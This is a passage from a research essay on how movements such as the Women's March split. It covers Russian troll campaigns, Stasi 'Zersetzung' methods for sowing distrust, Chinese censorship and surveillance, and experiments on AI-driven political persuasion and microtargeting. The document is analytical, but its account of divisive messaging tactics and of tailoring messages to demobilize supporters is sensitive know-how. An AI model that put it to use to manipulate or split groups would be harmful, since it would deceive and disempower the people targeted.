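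Shook had worried about antisemitism in the movement for some time but did not want to split it. In November 2018, after the actress Alyssa Milano refused to speak at the next march, Shook publicly asked all four co-chairs to resign. "There's no trust left," she told JTA (*Why the co-founder of the Women's March wants Linda Sarsour to step*). Sarsour first belittled her as "the one who made the Facebook event". The next day Sarsour posted an apology to the march's Jewish members, saying the leaders should have been "faster and clearer".

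It did not end the dispute. In January 2019 the Washington state chapter was preparing to dissolve because, according to its president, Angie Beem, the co-chairs were antisemitic. In *Turning the Women's March into a Mass Movement Was Never Going to Be Easy*, Taylor (2019) describes two national networks coordinating separate marches that month. In New York, the national organization ran one march, and the group that had planned the city's 2017 and 2018 marches ran the other.

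The loss of trust and the formal split are therefore clear, but the fall in turnout after 2017 is harder to interpret because crowds often shrink after a first protest. The Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg said in WHYY's *Women's March divisions offer lessons for Democrats on managing a big tent* that the division was irrelevant to most women. A retired teacher from Michigan was still travelling to Washington with her friends because they had decided the march was bigger than its organizers.

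This explanation accounts for the split better than the Russian campaign does. The people who left were real members who objected to things the leaders had said or done. The alleged remarks at the first meeting came before there was a march for the Russian accounts to attack. The 2018 crisis began with Mallory, whereas those accounts had focused on Sarsour. The National Interest's *Did Russian Trolls Really Fracture the Women’s March?* says that conservative media produced much more of the criticism than the trolls did. It also quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who thought the Russians had not disrupted the march at all.

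Barry's story said that the Russian campaign "did not invent these social divisions", but Fox News reported that the Times had called the outrage a Russian fabrication. The JNS columnist complained that the story excused Sarsour and Mallory.

The Russian accounts could still have made matters worse. Some called Sarsour a "Jew Hating Muslim", which is close to what members later said about the leadership. A year of false accusations might also have made the co-chairs slower to recognize a fair one and members reluctant to raise a concern that sounded like the abuse. Nobody has tested these possibilities.

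### Effects on ordinary users

Two studies looked for changes in Americans who saw the IRA's posts. Neither could randomly assign people to see them, since exposing the public to hostile propaganda would be unethical. Both instead compared people's answers to repeated surveys with their Twitter activity.

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) used surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats from October and November 2017, in the middle of the campaign against Sarsour. It mainly compared 44 people who first interacted with an IRA account between the two surveys with 1,106 who had not interacted with one. It found no significant effect on any of six measures: feelings about the other party, willingness to mix with its members, two measures of political ideology, the number of political accounts a person followed,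 and the share of those accounts on the person's own side.

A simple comparison involving a group as small as 44 people has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, so it could easily miss a modest effect. Bail and colleagues also ran a longer comparison, covering February 2016 to April 2018, with 213 people who had interacted with the accounts. It also showed no effect, but it measured only where people placed themselves between liberal and conservative. The researchers suggest that the trolls mostly reached people whose views were already firm. Even among people who interacted with them, the trolls accounted for an average of 0.1 per cent of likes, mentions and retweets.

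*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) covers the 2016 election. The researchers tracked 1,496 people from April until the vote and collected the posts of every account these people followed to record what they might have seen. One per cent of participants accounted for 70 per cent of potential exposures to posts from Russian accounts. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant could have seen about 4 of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

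Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's policy views, perceptions of how far apart the candidates were, or votes. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion, they could rule out anything larger than a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations. They estimated that exposure lowered the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent range from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. They also found no benefit to Trump when they counted Clinton supporters who moved to a third party or stayed at home.

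The evidence is mixed. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes a working paper that found people changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after the IRA's automated accounts contacted them, but this finding is only a correlation.

These results make it unlikely that the IRA changed the politics of large numbers of Americans, but they provide little evidence about the Women's March. Bail and colleagues asked people about the opposing party, not about their allies. A Democrat who stopped trusting Sarsour and gave up marching might have given the same answers in both surveys. Eady and colleagues collected their data before the march existed. They found that strong Republicans were the most exposed, seeing about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. If that pattern continued into 2017, few of the feminists the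 fake personas addressed would have seen their posts, though the IRA changed its aims after the election.

A national sample of 1,500 people would probably not include any of the few dozen co-chairs, chapter presidents and invited speakers who decided whether the coalition stayed together. This is a bigger gap because, as in Granovetter's crowd, a change in one person can matter much more than the average change. A rumour can also harm organizers who don't believe it, since hate mail takes up their time and attention.

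Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. A movement could suffer similarly if its leaders dismissed members' real complaints as foreign propaganda.

### A split without a known saboteur

Coalitions that grow quickly can break up quickly even without an outside campaign. Alvisi and Tesconi (2026), in *Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation*, traced this in the Italian protests against low wages and the cost of living in October 2026. The organizers, who called themselves Italia in Piazza ("Italy in the Square"), opened an Instagram page on 4 October and moved to the messaging service Telegram when their WhatsApp community reached its size limit. On 7 October one account created a national chat and 15 regional ones within 40 minutes. The network eventually had 19 chats and six core administrators.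 Its members had varied politics. In the wider set of protest chats, 47 per cent of messages expressing a political position were left-wing, 32 per cent were against the political system as a whole and 6 per cent were right-wing.

Thousands demonstrated on 17 October, and clashes with police and looting followed in Milan, Turin and Bologna. The next day a splinter group, Movimento 17 Ottobre, opened its own chat. It accused Italia in Piazza of tolerating racism and fascism and of shutting participants out of decisions. On 20 October the original national chat and most regional ones became inaccessible. Their administrators blamed Telegram, but Alvisi and Tesconi could not establish the cause. Some administrators opened a replacement within hours, called for organized, non-violent protest and told members that the splinter group's next demonstrations were not theirs.

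Only 185 accounts appeared in both new chats, about 7 per cent of the known users of each. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and did not check its labels against human judgements. The model classed 1.7 per cent of messages in the splinter chat as promoting violence or hate, compared with 0.14 per cent in the replacement chat. The last message in the splinter chat appeared on 23 October, five days after the chat opened.

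Alvisi and Tesconi report no sign of outside manipulation, but they did not test for it. They found very little contact between the protest chats and established political communities on Telegram. Of the 6,381 chat members they could observe, 11 also belonged to conspiracy groups, seven to radical-right groups and one to a radical-left group. This is some evidence against an open takeover by one of those communities, but it would not reveal an operator using a new account and a fake persona. They also removed messages from bots before their analysis.

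Disagreements over tactics and who made the decisions split the Italian coalition one day after its first large demonstrations. The Women's March grew almost as suddenly, from a Facebook event to a national protest in about ten weeks, but did not formally split for nearly two years. A split in a coalition that grew this quickly is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, even when someone was trying to cause one.

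### Telling a cause from an amplifier

If the Russian accounts only amplified the dispute, the same members would have left for the same reasons without them, though perhaps with less publicity. If the accounts caused the split, at least some decisive departures would not have happened without them. In a middle case, the accounts hastened a break that was already likely.

The 1,157 right-wing accounts that used the same language as the Russians may have copied it from them, but the IRA's staff also took material from American fringe outlets. Researchers could use the dates of posts to see who used a phrase first, and whether Russian accounts raised the complaints about Farrakhan before members did.

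A claim that the operators had made up would be easier to trace. The FBI's false offers of housing in Chicago were easy to trace because the addresses existed nowhere else. If a chapter had cited a quotation falsely attributed to Sarsour when it left, and researchers could trace the quotation to a Russian account, that would be strong evidence that the campaign influenced the chapter's decision.

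Comparing chapters would also help. If chapters with similar earlier complaints left more often when their leaders had seen many Russian posts than when they had seen few, that would suggest the posts had an effect. But researchers would also need to know what the leaders thought beforehand, since people who already distrusted the co-chairs might have sought out hostile accounts.

Russian public holidays offer a way around this problem, because the trolls posted less on those days for reasons unrelated to American politics. The holiday study used these drops to look for effects on daily election odds. Researchers could use the same drops to check whether real users also criticized the march less on those days. This method could detect a quick response to the posts, but not a loss of trust over many months.

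The best evidence would be the organizers' emails, meeting minutes and private messages from 2017 and 2018. These could show what worried members, where they had heard about it, and whether it changed anyone's mind about staying.

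## Surveillance of dissent in East Germany and China

Secret police routinely collect material like the organizers' private messages, which might settle what split the Women's March. Through surveillance, a government can learn who belongs to a movement, who trusts whom within it, and what each member fears, such as losing a job or having a secret exposed. The FBI learned these things about a limited set of groups, but East Germany and China have watched whole populations.

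Surveillance can weaken a movement in three ways. People may stay away because they think someone is watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The police may arrest the movement's most important members. They may also use what they know to turn members against one another, which is the only one of the three that requires a message.

Fear, arrests or rumours could each stop the riot in Granovetter's example, where 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99. If fear raises everyone's threshold by one, nobody starts. If the police arrest the person with a threshold of 0 the night before, nobody starts either. If a rumour convinces the person with a threshold of 1 that the first rioter works for the police, the riot ends with one participant. Counting participants would hardly distinguish these cases. Most of the good measurements from East Germany and China also concern things other than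 personalized messages.

### Zersetzung

In January 1976, East Germany's secret police, the Ministry for State Security (MfS, or Stasi), issued Directive 1/76, which told officers how to break up opposition groups by *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition". *Die Methoden der Stasi*, a set of teaching materials from the Stasi files agency (BStU), reprints the main passages. Officers had to provoke, exploit and deepen differences among "hostile-negative forces" to splinter, paralyse, disorganize and isolate them.

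The directive lists methods that the Stasi considered proven. Officers could ruin a person's reputation by mixing true, checkable facts with believable false claims that could not be disproved. They could arrange for someone to fail at work to destroy their self-confidence. Inside a group, they could spread suspicion, use members' personal weaknesses to stir up rivalries, and keep everyone so busy with internal problems that they did little else. They could also keep members apart, for instance by assigning them jobs in distant places.

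Stasi officers used anonymous letters and telephone calls, rumours, and compromising photographs of real or faked meetings. They could also summon someone to a government office and give an implausible reason. The directive does not explain why, but friends who heard the reason would presumably wonder what the person had really been doing there.

Officers had to adapt these methods creatively to each case, so the letters and rumours were tailored messages. They resembled the FBI's letters, but the Stasi preferred to use trusted informers. Under the full directive, the MfS's *Richtlinie 1/76* (1976), informers also had to watch suspects at work, at home and in their free time, and prepare efforts to draw people out of hostile groups. A further instruction in 1985 recommended recruiting from church youth groups, students of theology and the arts, and people with a strong interest in the environment,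 because the Stasi expected opposition to form in these circles. Officers had to keep watching a group's former members after it dissolved.

The Stasi often used division instead of arrest. According to LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024), an essay from the Brandenburg state commissioner on the communist dictatorship, the West was watching East Germany more closely by the mid-1970s, and the state wanted its repression to look less public and brutal. Stasi Mediathek's *Richtlinie 1/76 zur Bearbeitung Operativer Vorgänge* (1976) says that officers used Zersetzung mainly when an arrest seemed politically unwise. But the directive also recommended using it alongside prosecution, especially to smash groups. If a group collapsed after both, its files might not show which one caused the collapse.

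The teaching materials describe one case with a known outcome. In 1966 an informer called "Thomas Baumann", then a soldier, met a woman who was planning to leave the country secretly. The Stasi had given him the assignment in writing and had him sign it. She gave up her plan, which the materials describe as a success for the Stasi. This is a rare example of an individual approach followed by the result the Stasi wanted, though it concerned one person's planned escape, not a group's joint action. The directive is good evidence of what the Stasi was trying to do, but it doesn't show how often the methods worked.

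### Informers and trust after 1990

Economists have better measurements of the informers' lasting effect than anyone has of the letters' effect. In the 1980s the Stasi had about 142,000 unofficial informers, or one for every 120 East Germans. They were ordinary people who reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) asked whether people from counties with more informers were less trusting after German reunification in 1990.

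Simply comparing counties gives a misleading picture of how surveillance affected trust. People from counties with more informers were slightly more trusting of strangers, possibly because the Stasi sent more informers to places where people were already inclined to cooperate. Lichter and colleagues therefore needed differences in surveillance that had nothing to do with the residents.

The researchers compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a Stasi district border. East Germany's central government made nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office decided how to secure its own territory. The paired counties therefore had the same laws and similar histories, but one might have had many more informers than the other. The researchers also removed the influence of local conditions on each county's informer density by using only the part they could predict from the average in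 the rest of its district.

A large survey had begun interviewing East Germans in June 1990. This let the researchers link people to the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they later moved. The average county had about 38 active informers per 10,000 people. An extra 14 per 10,000, which is one standard deviation, had these effects:

| Outcome | Years of the survey | Effect |
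|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 2003 and 2008 | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 2005 and 2009 | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Interest in politics | 1990–2010 | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Political engagement | 1990–2010 | 0.18 standard deviations lower |

The effect on trust is small and fairly uncertain, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.03 to 0.17 standard deviations, but it was still detectable more than a decade after the Stasi was dissolved. Before East Germany existed, the more heavily watched county in each pair did not differ noticeably from its neighbour in voter turnout, unemployment or support for extreme parties, which makes an older cause less likely.

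Selective arrest does not seem to explain these results, because they barely changed when the researchers accounted for local political arrests between 1984 and 1988. Turnout was already lower in heavily watched places in the 1990 elections, so the loss of faith in others did not begin only after 1992, when people gained the right to read their files and could learn who had informed on them. But informers both watched people and carried out Zersetzung, so their number captures the fear of being watched as well as the damage done by Zersetzung. The study therefore does not measure the effect of personalized messages specifically. It also measured trust in strangers, whereas a coalition depends on trust between people who know one another or at least know each other's organizations.

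Mass protest was still possible in East Germany despite low trust. Late in 1989, with the informer network still in place, demonstrations helped bring down the government, and protesters occupied Stasi offices across the country. Granovetter's model allows for this, since people whom surveillance has deterred for years can still turn out if enough of them lose their fear at the same time.

### Deleting and distracting in China

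China's government can influence what people know about a protest without sending them anything. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) examines which posts the censors removed. In the first half of 2011, the researchers downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could reach them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. Censors deleted about 13 per cent of the posts, usually within a day.

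The researchers identified 87 surges of discussion and sorted them by the event behind each. When the event involved a protest, or a person or nationalist cause that had brought crowds out before, the share of posts that censors deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher during the surge than at other times. The share fell by 1 point during surges about government policy and by 4 points during surges about ordinary news.

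Chinese censors deleted about 80 per cent of posts about the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou, whether the posts supported the state or criticized it. On three other sensitive topics, including the one-child policy, they deleted about 10 per cent of supportive and critical posts alike. One post they left up called a city government "shameless with greed".

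King and colleagues conclude that the censors aimed to prevent collective action, not criticism. They define collective action broadly, to include almost any crowd set in motion by someone other than the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, a rumour that iodine in salt would protect against radiation led to a rush to buy it. Censors deleted many posts about the rush, although the shoppers had no common project and were, if anything, competing for the same salt. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of Chinese media censorship, contrasts King and colleagues' conclusion with research arguing that the Communist Party tends to ban news that threatens its legitimacy.

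This kind of censorship removes the same posts for every reader, so it is not personalized messaging. It could still lower turnout, because a person who will march only if 1,000 others do cannot count those whose posts were removed. The study does not show how large this effect is. Its data also could not include posts that people were too frightened to write, and it did not cover arrests.

The government also adds posts of its own. Many Chinese internet users believed that it paid people 50 cents a post to argue with its critics online, and called them the "50c party". In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) tested this belief with emails leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in southern China. The emails contained 43,757 fabricated posts, nearly all from government offices, whose staff apparently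 wrote them as part of their jobs.

The posts rarely argued with anyone. In a random sample of 200, the researchers found none that attacked critics, defended the government in a dispute or taunted foreign countries. They estimate that about 80 per cent of all the posts were "cheerleading", such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs and patriotic slogans. The posts arrived in bursts, often around events that might bring people onto the streets. On the evening of deadly riots in Shanshan, in the western region of Xinjiang, the district reported producing hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development.

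King and colleagues extrapolated from Zhanggong to estimate that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year. The leak contained 30,215 posts from one year, but it covered only 202 of the district's 1,031 accounts that seemed to exist just to publish fabricated posts. Adjusting for the missing accounts gives about 154,000 posts, or 0.53 per internet user. The researchers applied that rate to Jiangxi, the surrounding province, and then extended the result to the country.

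The calculation inconsistently assumes about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi when estimating the province's posts, but 14.7 million when working out the rate for the rest of China. Using either figure throughout would lower the national total to about 328 million. A bigger uncertainty is whether one district with fewer than half a million people is typical of China. A follow-up survey gives some evidence that the pattern was not purely local. When the researchers privately asked suspected commentators across the country whether they had experience of this work, 59 per cent said yes, compared with 57 per cent of commentators known from the leak and 19 per cent of other users.

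Distraction does not change people's opinions of their allies. Someone who misses the news of a protest because their feed is full of tributes to martyrs thinks no worse of the protesters and may join them next time, whereas someone who believes that a partner group has betrayed them may refuse to join even with plenty of notice. A campaign to divide groups would need posts telling one group that another was to blame. The Zhanggong sample contained no such posts, and the emails included instructions for commentators to "promote unity and stability".

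The Zhanggong posts count as an influence operation, since they hid the government's role and many came from fake personas. But they were not personalized, and they predate China's "cyber special operations" against its critics. King and colleagues inferred from the posts' content and timing that they were meant to distract, but did not measure whether they distracted anyone.

### Arresting a few instead of pleasing everyone

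Better information can also change how a government treats people who never open a political website. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from the problem that dictators do not know who opposes them. Suppose 20 of a county's 100,000 residents would organize a protest if they got the chance. A government that cannot identify them can try to keep everybody content, perhaps by building clinics and roads, but it spends most of that money on people who would never have protested. If surveillance reveals the 20, the government can arrest them instead and save the money.

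Xu's theory therefore predicts more targeted repression and less general spending as surveillance improves. Xu tested this with a difference-in-differences design. Chinese counties acquired digital surveillance systems at different times, so Xu could compare how counties changed after acquiring them with how other counties changed over the same period. Surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists, and provide fewer public goods.

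This method assumes that the counties would have changed in similar ways without the surveillance. That is a strong assumption, because officials may install surveillance where they already expect trouble, and would probably have made more arrests there anyway.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of Chinese government contracts with data on AI companies and on unrest across the country since the early 2010s. They found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

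Protests tend to die down after a peak whatever the police buy, so a before-and-after comparison could not establish the second finding. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which affects whether people gather but has little to do with earlier police purchases. Weather that normally favours protest produced less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology.

Of the Chinese studies, this one comes closest to showing that surveillance itself reduces collective action, but it does not show how. Cameras might help the police find and arrest the organizers of one protest, or they might frighten people away from the next. Either could happen without anyone losing trust in an ally. Xu's study is more directly about selective arrest. A list of the 20 likely organizers would be as useful for sending them divisive messages as for arresting them, but neither study covered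 messages.

### Getting used to being watched

Recent research has paid more attention to how people feel about surveillance than to whether it stops them from organizing. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two survey experiments in China with more than 2,000 people. They examined how willing participants were to accept four increasingly intrusive forms of digital control, starting with cameras in public places, and how knowing that the state meant to control them affected their answers. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka used a survey experiment and 50 interviews to study how people react emotionally when they learn about digital surveillance and censorship that the state normally conceals.

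Such experiments can isolate the effect of knowing about surveillance, because the researchers decide who receives the information. But the opinions people give in a survey may not predict whether they will protest. Someone who objects to cameras, for example, may still avoid marching past one. Respondents in an authoritarian state may also hesitate to criticize surveillance for the same reasons they might hesitate to protest.

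The chilling effect may also wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules because they police themselves and watch one another, but that this effect weakens as they get used to monitoring and reassess the risk of disobeying. The East German results look different, since distrust there outlasted the Stasi. This may be because people can learn from experience how often cameras get them into trouble, whereas East Germans could rarely find out which of their friends were informers. The contrast is only suggestive, because the Chinese study measures obedience to rules while the East German results measure trust in other people.

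Democracies now use some of the same technology. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a study of six AI systems from democracies and authoritarian states. The systems include vans with live facial recognition, which 13 British police forces use to identify suspects, and the American company Flock Safety's cameras, which read number plates in neighbourhoods and outside businesses. A camera near a union hall could record who regularly attends meetings, which the FBI once needed an informer to find out. Courts and journalists may make it riskier for police in a democracy to misuse such records, but people who distrust those safeguards might stay at home anyway.

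Researchers could estimate how many people surveillance keeps away from protests by randomly choosing which of several similar marches the police cover with facial recognition, announcing the choice in advance, and comparing turnout. Counts of cameras or vans do not measure this. Arrest records would help distinguish the effects of fear from those of selective arrests. Detecting division among the participating groups would also require surveys of how much they trust each other.

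## Targeted political messages: persuading voters and keeping them home

The Stasi was usually also watching or harassing the people who received its anonymous letters, so nobody can tell what the letters themselves achieved. Researchers can measure the effects of political campaign messages more easily by randomly assigning people to receive different messages and comparing the results.

In an experiment, a tailored message will usually do better than no message, because most competent arguments persuade a few people. To learn whether the tailoring itself helped, researchers have to compare the tailored message with the best single message they could have sent to everyone.

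### What tailoring adds to a good argument

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues made this comparison in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They showed more than 23,000 Americans advertisements for either an immigration bill or a universal basic income, then used machine learning to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person. New participants saw either the advertisement predicted to work best on them, the one that had worked best overall, or a random one.

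The targeted advertisements were about 70 per cent more persuasive on average than the alternatives. However, most of the advantage came from advertisements about one of the two policies, and it shrank in a second experiment, where the researchers used targeting to choose which policy to advertise. According to MIT Sloan, targeting by a combination of attributes, such as ideology, age and moral values, worked no better than targeting by one. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." His comment is easier to reconcile with the 70 per cent figure if the advertisements had small effects overall. If the best general advertisement raised support by 2 points, for example, one that was 70 per cent more persuasive would raise it by 3.4.

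A campaign that uses a language model no longer has to produce and test many advertisements first. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote 200-word arguments on the spot for 8,587 Americans, who had reported ten facts about themselves, such as age, religion and party. Some participants read an argument tailored to between one and nine of these facts. Others read an argument tailored to a different sort of person, an argument written without any personal data, or nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each type of argument added to agreement, compared with reading nothing.

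| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to someone else | No personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The generic argument did slightly better than the tailored one on average, though that difference could be due to chance. Its lead on China and NATO is harder to explain by chance. Giving GPT-4 more facts about a reader made almost no difference. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest arguments may appeal to most people, or that GPT-4 has a crude idea of what groups such as older Democrats believe and so writes to a stereotype. Later that year, they answered critics in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), stressing that they had tested only one model with one prompt and that they expected other experiments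 to find an advantage for tailoring.

A much larger experiment found that personalization made messages only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. To personalize the conversations, they told the model a participant's opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations that included personal data, or used such data to select the most promising reply at each turn. Personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect on average, with a 95 per cent range of 0.22 to 0.64. Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped about five times as much, raising the effect of a conversation from 8.3 points to 10.6. The prompts and training that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

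An experiment before Poland's 2025 presidential election suggests the same. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,118 Poles talk to an AI that argued for either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. With personalization, the two AIs' audiences ended up 9.9 points further apart on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. Removing the personalization narrowed this gap by an estimated 1.6 points, but the data are consistent with anything from a 6-point reduction to a 3-point increase. Telling the AI to avoid facts narrowed the gap by 7.7 points.

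Personalization seemed to matter more for turnout. Trzaskowski's supporters rated their likelihood of voting 4.4 points higher after talking to his AI than after talking to Nawrocki's, and this difference disappeared without personalization. But Nawrocki's AI, if anything, did better with his own supporters when it didn't personalize. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the two other variants in the experiment, including the one without facts, also did worse than the personalized version, so that version may have benefited from which participants it happened to get.

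*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports the result that seems most favourable to personalization. In the study, 820 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In some debates the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, job status and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, participants had 82 per cent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view. The version published in 2025, with 900 participants, gives nearly the same figure.

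The 82 per cent figure compares personalized GPT-4 with human debaters who had no personal information, so it combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a person with an AI. Without the information, GPT-4 had 21 per cent higher odds of persuading participants than the human debaters did, a difference that chance could explain. Dividing 1.82 by 1.21 suggests that the information raised the odds by about 50 per cent. That would be a bigger gain than the other experiments found, but it is based on 150 debates in each group, and even the 82 per cent figure has an uncertainty range of 26 to 161 per cent. The percentage increase in odds is also larger than the increase in the share of people persuaded. If a third of participants came round to a human opponent's view, 82 per cent higher odds would mean that just under half came round to personalized GPT-4's.

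Researchers who tailor messages to personality have also reported gains. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, estimated that matching a political advertisement's style to the reader's personality would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that the gain persisted when a pop-up told people about the targeting. In both studies, participants rated how persuasive an advertisement seemed, which is weaker evidence than a change in their opinion of the policy. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) measured opinions directly in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Their AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but they found no clear advantage for tailored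 messages over a single generic one.

A campaign that wants to persuade people would therefore gain little from compiling a file on each voter. This is only limited reassurance for a coalition, because in nearly all these experiments the sender argued for the same position to everyone and tailored only the way of arguing. The FBI used its files to decide what to allege, and the allegation depended on a quarrel between particular people. An experiment that tailors a case for NATO to the reader's age and religion cannot show whether the FBI's method works.

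### Persuading and dissuading

Tailoring may be more useful for putting people off than for persuading them. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) tested this in Britain with messages about net zero, the goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions until removals balance what remains.

At the end of March 2025, researchers asked each person in a nationally representative sample to choose between two climate messages, four times. A message could open on a positive or negative note and promise either security or economic growth. In each of five areas (energy and industry, homes, transport, natural resources, and trade), it could pledge a ban, a tax rise, a tax incentive or public investment, or make no pledge. A computer combined these elements at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one raised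 or lowered a message's chance of being chosen. For example, people chose more than 55 per cent of the messages that pledged £5 billion a year for cleaner fuels and vehicles.

The researchers used these choices to train a model to predict which combination a given person would like or dislike. They also used them to build one broad message from the ingredients that were most popular overall. This message opened positively, stressed energy security, offered tax incentives for sustainable buildings and renewable energy companies, and promised investment in transport and natural resources. They then tested the tailored and broad messages on a separate sample, alongside a control group.

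The broad message did best. Support for net zero policies was 52 per cent among people who read it, compared with 42 per cent in the control group. It also made people more likely to say they would vote for a party that backs net zero. Tailored messages beat it only among people who already favoured climate action.

However, messages that the model predicted people would dislike lowered support by more than well-matched messages raised it. *Communicating Net Zero*, an earlier conference abstract about the project, presented targeting as a way to communicate popular climate policies. The researchers now warn that it suits campaigns against climate policy better, because an opponent can show each person only the proposals that person dislikes.

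A campaign to discourage an opponent's supporters could use real proposals, showing drivers a fuel tax and homeowners a ban on gas boilers. Discouraging support may be easier than winning it because a person must find a whole package acceptable to support it, but needs only one serious objection to reject it. A coalition's programme is also a package, so an opponent could show dockworkers the demand that would harm them most and show fishing families a different one.

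The British result gives this idea only limited support, for two reasons. First, Sorace and colleagues don't report testing a single message made of the ingredients that most people disliked. Since one popular message beat tailored appeals, one unpopular message might also beat tailored deterrents, and then the opponent would not need anybody's data. Second, they measured support for a policy, and a dockworker who dislikes one of the coalition's demands may still trust the fishing families and march with them.

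The earlier GPT-4 experiment shows that a poor match alone does not put people off. Arguments tailored to the wrong person still raised agreement by 3.1 points on average, because they were written to persuade someone. The harmful messages in the British experiment were mismatched in a different way, since they contained policies that the reader was likely to dislike.

### From opinions to actions

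Collective action depends on people's behavior, but until recently nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measured their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both among 14,779 British adults.

Each participant chatted with a language model for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade them to sign a real petition without revealing this. The petitions came from organizations such as the Electoral Reform Society and Save the Children, and covered subjects from voting reform to the treatment of pigs. In the control group, the model discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. To count as a signatory, a participant had to open a separate page, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization.

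In the first experiment, with 8,000 people in September 2025, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950 people in March 2026, the increase was 19.7 points. Participants also gave more money to the organizations behind the petitions.

The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between their effects on support for the petition and on signing it was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. A correlation of 1 would mean the two effects rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean neither predicted the other.

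These figures are imprecise because there are so few data points. The 95 per cent ranges are −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.78 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The results for individual strategies are more informative. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the worst of the eight at producing signatures, adding 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies added 23.7, and helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2.

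Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. This matters for demobilization because a coalition's members already support its cause. If a conversation can get supporters to act without changing their minds, another might keep them home without doing so either. None of these experiments tested that, and discouragement might not work as well as encouragement.

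In the American part of the study by Lin and colleagues, about 2,300 people talked in 2024 with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. An AI on a person's own side made them more likely to say they would vote, by 2.4 points for Harris supporters and 2.6 for Trump supporters. An AI on the opposite side barely changed their intention to vote. This is a little evidence that a good case for the rival candidate does not keep people at home, though a message focused on the futility of voting might.

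Signing a petition is also an easy test of action, because it takes a minute, is free, and, unlike joining Granovetter's crowd, does not depend on how many others take part. The researchers paid participants to have the conversation, and a campaign might struggle to get seven minutes of anyone's attention. The experiments also did not compare personalized conversations with generic ones. The findings on personalization therefore come almost entirely from measures of opinion, which may not reliably predict who will turn up.

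### Campaigns to keep people at home

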